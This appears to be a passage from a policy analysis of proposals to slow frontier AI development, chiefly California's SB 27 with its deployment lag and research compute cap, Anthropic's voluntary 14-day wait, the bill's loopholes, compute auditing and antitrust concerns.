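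Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants in law. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

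Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. The pledge does gain little time, but it may be more useful as a rehearsal, because Anthropic will have to work out which staff and automated systems can use a new model, and a regulator could learn from the answers. The training delay may also be worthwhile if it makes the company's models harder to steal, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

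### What SB 27 would require

On 7 December, a week after Amodei's second essay, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill that contains both a waiting period and a compute cap. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving companies.

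Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. The R&D compute cap would limit the share of its computing power that a developer may use for frontier AI research, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. The waiting period, which Lifland and colleagues call a deployment lag, would run from the developer's last change to a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier AI.

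From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. Developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work.

The bill does not yet specify its most important numbers, which are the cap, the length of the lag and the percentage of revenue used to calculate fines. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that devotes 66% of its computing power to making AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. A cap of 60% would barely affect this company, whereas one of 15% would cut its research computing by more than three-quarters. But if its total computing power then doubled every year, its research computing would return to the original amount in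 a little over two years. A fixed percentage therefore limits progress less and less as a company buys chips. The Office of Emergency Services could adjust the cap every quarter, according to Focal News.

The fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue if that is higher. If legislators chose 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $50 million a day for one violation, more than a third of its average daily revenue. At 0.001%, the $1 million figure would apply instead, which the company could easily afford. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, either by seeking fines or by asking a court to order a company to comply. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

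The April start looks optimistic. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A new state law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Congress could also override the state law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan federal draft that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei now opposes broad federal limits on the states. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which differs from the position in Anthropic's October draft.

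### A new model on day 10

Suppose SB 27 passes with a 60-day lag, and a large developer finished training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP ten days ago.

| Use on day 10 | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | Yes |
| Testing it for dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| Having it look for weaknesses in the company's own network | Yes |
| Training it further | Yes, but the 60 days start again |
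| Having it write code to train its successor | No |
| Using its ideas to redesign its successor | No |
| Giving that research to a model whose weights have not changed for 70 days | Yes |
| Giving that research to a brand-new model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| Letting a start-up customer use the new model for AI research | Yes |

Anthropic's voluntary rule would let the company start using the model for its own research the following week, while this version of SB 27 would make it wait another 50 days. The waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, so a company that adjusted its model every week would never complete it. Such a company would probably set aside an unchanged copy for research and keep improving another for customers.

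Some uses are harder to classify. Drafting a contract, for example, is neither AI research nor one of the permitted activities. Safety work is a bigger problem because some of it also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones, began largely as a safety technique and then helped turn language models into commercial products. A company could describe such work as safety research and begin it on day 1. Larsen and Dean would count any project that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule would close the loophole, but a company would have to fit some valuable safety work within its cap or postpone it.

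### Ways around the bill

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27, and their group has advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. They still think the bill has serious gaps, above all the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with a series of small new models, which they think are probably already better than the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow it to use.

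How much the exemption weakens the lag depends on how fast training methods improve and how large the older models are. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as a six-month-old model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵, or a year-old one trained with 6 × 10²⁵. At that rate, the exemption would weaken a six-month lag but not always defeat it. But the sixfold estimate is from 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Small models are also cheaper to run, so a company could use many more of them at once. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which seems right for a law aimed at how companies use models.

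The $1 billion test has a similar weakness because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could spend far more than that on research and still escape the cap by doing enough of it on smaller models. Start-ups could also use a frontier company's newest model for AI research without any lag, and their computing would not count towards the company's cap. If the company then bought a start-up or hired its staff, it would gain the results of that research.

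Compliance would be hard to check at first. The bill requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. The bill also measures computing in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. A company with several types of chip could assign its research to the chips that make the reported share smallest.

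Larsen and Dean propose a stricter system. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, convert the different chips to a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer version of the proposal, suggests publishing a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company has classified as something other than capability research. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. Measurements this imprecise could still distinguish a company at 20% from one at 66%.

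Lifland and colleagues also worry that the law would take effect too late. One member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees a 50% chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would begin. The others expect this later in the year. A waiting period could still slow progress after that point, but legislators would have little time to correct a badly chosen number.

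### Capping research or blocking dangerous models

Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants the government to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. This rule would tie restrictions to danger, since a company could continue if it made its models safer. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, would also rather block the internal use of models than move computing power away from research.

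The AI Futures Project prefers the cap. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises systems in which a company must persuade outside auditors that its model is safe before it may continue development. Nobody yet knows how to make that case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on contestable judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. They could also favour some companies over others.

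Westover argues that dangers would remain even if every model were judged perfectly. A spy could steal a company's training methods before it had built anything dangerous. A company that promises to stop when it gets close to danger may also find that stopping takes longer than it expected. Slowing down immediately would show rivals and foreign governments that the company was serious, which a promise to stop later would not do. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month lag or a strict limit on research computing, perhaps 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026 or even zero.

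One drawback of a cap is that it treats careful and reckless companies alike. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues themselves considered a limit on risk the ideal system if governments could run it well. A risk limit would give companies a reason to choose safer methods even if those methods needed ten times as much computing. A cap instead encourages companies to get as much capability as possible from each permitted chip. The group's current position is compatible with its earlier one, because the group objects mainly to relying on risk assessments before anyone knows how to do them properly.

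For the next year or so, the AI Futures Project has the better argument. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up research. Judging whether a company's safety measures match its models' capabilities would be even harder, while auditing computing use is mostly accounting. But a cap provides no reason to stop using a model that turns out to be dangerous, so a government that adopted one would still need the power to block individual models.

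In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research. They consider the two policies about equally good and would combine them, as SB 27 does.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take computing power for extra safety research from serving customers instead of from capability research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting computing power from customers to early safety research reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can yet measure. Still, they suggest that a minimum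 for safety computing, which SB 27 would let the state set, deserves as much attention as the cap on research.

### Undefined terms, regulatory capture and antitrust law

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica doubts that a government can ban or pause something it has not defined. He asks whether it counts as self-improvement when a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or when an agent runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear answer, nobody can tell what a ban would forbid. This objection is strong against another package of bills introduced in California on 7 December, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

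A clear definition can also leave a loophole. Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as happening without human involvement, so a company could escape a ban with that wording by adding token human approval. The Beijing statement's red line has the same loophole.

Waiting periods and compute caps reduce the definition problem because they don't require anyone to decide when self-improvement has begun. Under SB 27, both of Lorica's examples would be forbidden during the waiting period if the agents ran on the new model and were working on frontier AI, and the computing for both would count towards the cap. Someone must still separate frontier research from other work, but a mistake would matter less. If an auditor wrongly counted a project as research, the company would lose a little of its compute allowance, whereas under a ban it would have to stop the project.

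*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the Californian bills place meaningful restrictions only on frontier companies, which would be worse off. That answers the simplest version of the charge, since a small start-up would face neither the cap nor the lag.

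A percentage cap would preserve the leading company's advantage. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while a rival with 200,000 could use only 30,000. The rival could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. A growing challenger would also come under the cap just as its spending passed $1 billion. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving every covered company the same absolute allowance, or by allowing companies with fewer chips a higher percentage.

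In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Customers would lose something if the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, whatever the motive. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and he acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

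Anthropic can wait 14 days without an agreement with its rivals, but it then bears the disadvantage alone, which is a reason to keep the wait short. A law such as SB 27 would bind each company separately, so each would know that its main American competitors faced the same limit without needing a private agreement. The lawsuit therefore gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a good reason to ask for legislation.
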